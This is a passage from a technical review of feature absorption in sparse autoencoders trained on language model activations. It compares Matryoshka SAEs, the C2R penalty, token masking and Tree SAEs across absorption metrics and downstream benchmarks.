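The evidence for extra hedging is less direct in language models. In ordinary SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found the most hedging at 4,096 latents or fewer, a range that includes the innermost level of 2,048 latents described above but not the wider inner levels. They also trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, with ten seeds per setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next one's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level 0.32 times the weight of the outermost, did better than 0 or 1 on sparse probing, feature splitting and one test of editing, and it kept absorption low. Reducing the inner levels' weight therefore helped, which suggests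 that those levels do some harm. But higher multiples did better on another editing test meant to measure much the same property, and they could not explain the disagreement.

### A penalty across the tokens of a batch

Jin and colleagues trace absorption to the fact that L1 and TopK judge each token separately. Their lemma, mentioned earlier, states that both favour full absorption. For L1, it extends the δ argument to features of any strength. Suppose the parent has strength a and the child strength b on a token, and the child's latent takes over a share α of the parent. The two latent values change from a and b to

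(1 − α)a and √(α²a² + b²)

The square root is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with legs αa and b, so as α rises, it grows more slowly than αa and the L1 penalty falls.

The lemma assumes that reconstruction stays equally good. Because a decoder column is a fixed direction, this holds exactly only when the ratio of a to b is the same for every token. The lemma also compares solutions only within a single family.

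C2R, short for cross-sample consistency regularization, adds a penalty that looks at all the tokens in a batch together. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder column and adds

ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖)

where ρ is the cosine between the two columns, or 0 if the cosine is negative. The vector zᵢ lists latent i's values on every token in the batch, and ‖zᵢ‖ is its length. Squaring the values before adding them up makes it cheaper to have one latent do all the work for a feature than to spread the work over two.

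For a batch of 100 tokens with the toy frequencies, the parent is present on 25 tokens and the child on 5 of those. All strengths are 1, and the penalties come to:

| | No absorption | α = 1/3 | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (sum of values) | 30.0 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| ‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖ | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| ρ²(‖zᵢ‖ + ‖zⱼ‖) | 0 | 0.71 | 3.82 |

The lengths alone penalise full absorption but favour partial absorption. Jin and colleagues derive the point at which the sum of the lengths starts to rise:

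α = 1/(1 + √(A/B))

where A is the sum of the parent's squared values on tokens without the child, and B is the sum of the child's squared values. Here A/B = 20/5, so the turning point is 1/3. In their trained SAEs, 88.1% of absorbing pairs were above their turning points, and the median A/B was about 82. That puts a typical turning point near 0.10, so the lengths alone would reduce absorption to about 10% of the parent's strength. The factor ρ² removes the remaining incentive in this example, because it falls to zero when the columns are perpendicular.

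The main experiments added C2R to BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In a series of runs at an L0 of 100, absorption fell steadily as the weight of the penalty increased:

| Weight of C2R penalty | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.173 | 0.135 | 0.059 | 0.043 |

This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of two designs, because one number in the objective changes and absorption changes with it. Weights up to 5 preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but a weight of 10 made them worse, so Jin and colleagues chose 5.

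They then compared four designs, using five seeds each. One was OrtSAE, an earlier design from Korznikov and colleagues that penalises similar decoder columns directly:

| | Absorption rate | Average highest cosine between columns | Preservation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.960 |

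C2R had the highest score for preserving predictions, but the scores differed by at most 0.003. Matryoshka had the least absorption, although Jin and colleagues describe C2R as best on this measure when discussing the five-seed results. Matryoshka also had less absorption in four of five further comparisons, on other models, layers and training texts. The exception was Qwen3-8B, where even the BatchTopK SAE had an absorption rate of only 0.007.

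It is less certain that C2R's batch term helps much beyond keeping columns apart. The confidence intervals for C2R and OrtSAE overlap, but C2R had less absorption in all five further comparisons, including 0.041 against 0.098 on Llama 3 8B, so the batch term probably helps.

### Hiding words in the training text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, changed the input text but kept the same loss. Their method replaces a random 30% of the tokens in a passage with "..." before the language model processes it, then trains the SAE on the resulting activations. They reasoned that words which often appear together encourage the SAE to absorb a general feature into a specific one, and that masking breaks up these patterns.

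They applied masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, so the baseline already had little absorption. They report scores on which higher is better. Subtracted from 100, these give the following absorption rates:

| L0 | Gemma 2 2B, no masking | Gemma 2 2B, masking | Pythia-160M, no masking | Pythia-160M, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 8.4% | 6.6% |
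| 80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| 160 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

Masking helped at every L0 on Pythia but only at the two lower values on Gemma. The tables give no spread across seeds, and some of the differences are small. Masking half the tokens reduced absorption further on Pythia at an L0 of 20 but lowered the variance explained from 72.2% to 69.5%.

The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the spelling task well. "Short" starts with S whatever words surround it, and masking the word removes both features at once, so the parent and child remain in a strict hierarchy. Masking could work in another way. For example, the "..." tokens may need few latents, and because BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch, other tokens could use more during training. A higher L0 usually means less absorption. Measuring L0 on ordinary text after training would test this explanation.

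Masking is also harder than the other methods to interpret as a causal experiment. It changes the activations the SAE trains on, so a drop in absorption can't be attributed to the objective.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, make the hierarchy part of the architecture. Their SAE arranges its latents in layers, and a latent in one layer can have a parent in an earlier layer. A child's value counts only if its parent is active:

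child's final value = child's value if parent > 0, otherwise 0

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training occasionally moves dead children to other parents, favouring parents that are often active or leave large errors.

This rule prevents full absorption between an assigned parent and its child, because the child cannot activate when the parent is inactive. A latent can still absorb a general feature if that feature's latent is not its assigned parent.

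On layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had much less than TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than either. Their main drawback was that they had more dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid structure.

Cao and colleagues also found that a child latent sometimes fires only when its parent does, even though the two are unrelated in meaning. In one Tree SAE, the parent, latent 1343, fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Its child, latent 15275, fires on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the parent is only weakly active. Dense latents cause a similar problem. One that fired on 20% of tokens appeared to be the parent of many unrelated latents because it was active so often.

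Weak activations like these can also make an absorption score misleading. Suppose the parent's latent activates at 0.01 on "short", just enough to let the child's latent fire, and the child's latent supplies the other 99% of the "starts with S" direction. The original absorption metric would not count the word, because the parent's latent is still active. A score that measures each latent's share, like SAEBench's, would still detect nearly full absorption.

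### Whether less absorption means better recovery

An SAE's absorption score can improve while other measures get worse. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, less than half the rate with standard C2R. But the decoder columns became more alike than in the BatchTopK baseline, with an average maximum cosine similarity of 0.57, and the SAE preserved the model's predictions less well.

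Each design also has a built-in bias for or against hierarchies. Dorrell's result, described earlier, is that at an optimum under L1 no latent is active only when another is. Tree SAEs require each child latent to be active only when its parent is. Two researchers could train these designs on the same network and reach opposite conclusions about whether it organises concepts in hierarchies, so neither dictionary alone settles the question.

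A Matryoshka SAE might create a general latent even when the data have no general feature. Suppose two perpendicular features are each present alone on 10% of tokens and together on another 10%, and an inner level has one latent, no bias and no penalty. A latent along either feature accounts for half of the average squared length of the activations, while a latent along their sum accounts for three quarters. The latent along the sum would fire whenever either feature is present, so it would look like a parent of both.

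Synthetic data offer the best evidence that Matryoshka SAEs recover features better. *SynthSAEBench* tested five SAE designs, with five seeds per design at each L0, on its standard data, which include correlated features and 128 trees of parent and child features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1 and matched the true feature directions most closely, despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the data well by exploiting overlap between features, without learning the features themselves. The small loss of reconstruction in Matryoshka SAEs is therefore not a sign that they represent the underlying features less well.

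The scores average over all latents, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from reduced absorption. The data also suit the Matryoshka design, since most of the features belong to trees and a parent is always at least as common as its child. At low L0, many Matryoshka latents died and the advantage shrank.

Results on downstream tasks are mixed, partly because some of the tests are poor. Bussmann et al. and Jin et al. both report large gains on two editing tests. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether deleting a few latents removes an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, from a classifier. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether deleting the latents for one category leaves the others intact. In Chanin's audit, when the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better. When the tests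 deleted 10 latents, SCR fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs but for neither Matryoshka SAE, so longer training alone would make Matryoshka SAEs look better by comparison.

RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without affecting others, gave much more repeatable scores in the same audit. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on it in the usual range of L0. C2R scored about the same as BatchTopK on RAVEL, even though it cut absorption by about two thirds. Reducing absorption therefore doesn't reliably improve control over the model, and the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may come partly from other effects of nesting.

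Matryoshka training also does not guarantee that latents recur. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe Matryoshka latents as still redundant and unstable across runs. To find a reusable core of latents, they trained a series of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. After each run, they selected the latents with the largest estimated effect on the model's predictions, copied their encoder rows into the next SAE and retrained everything else. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Because each SAE inherited encoder rows from the one before, this result shows that those rows remained useful with a new decoder, but not that independent runs would find them.

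Masking modestly improved classifiers trained on SAE latents. Narayanaswamy and colleagues tested these classifiers on eight datasets that differed from the training data. At an L0 of 20, masking raised the average AUC by 2.4 points on Gemma and 1.5 on Pythia, but classifiers trained directly on the model's activations still did better.
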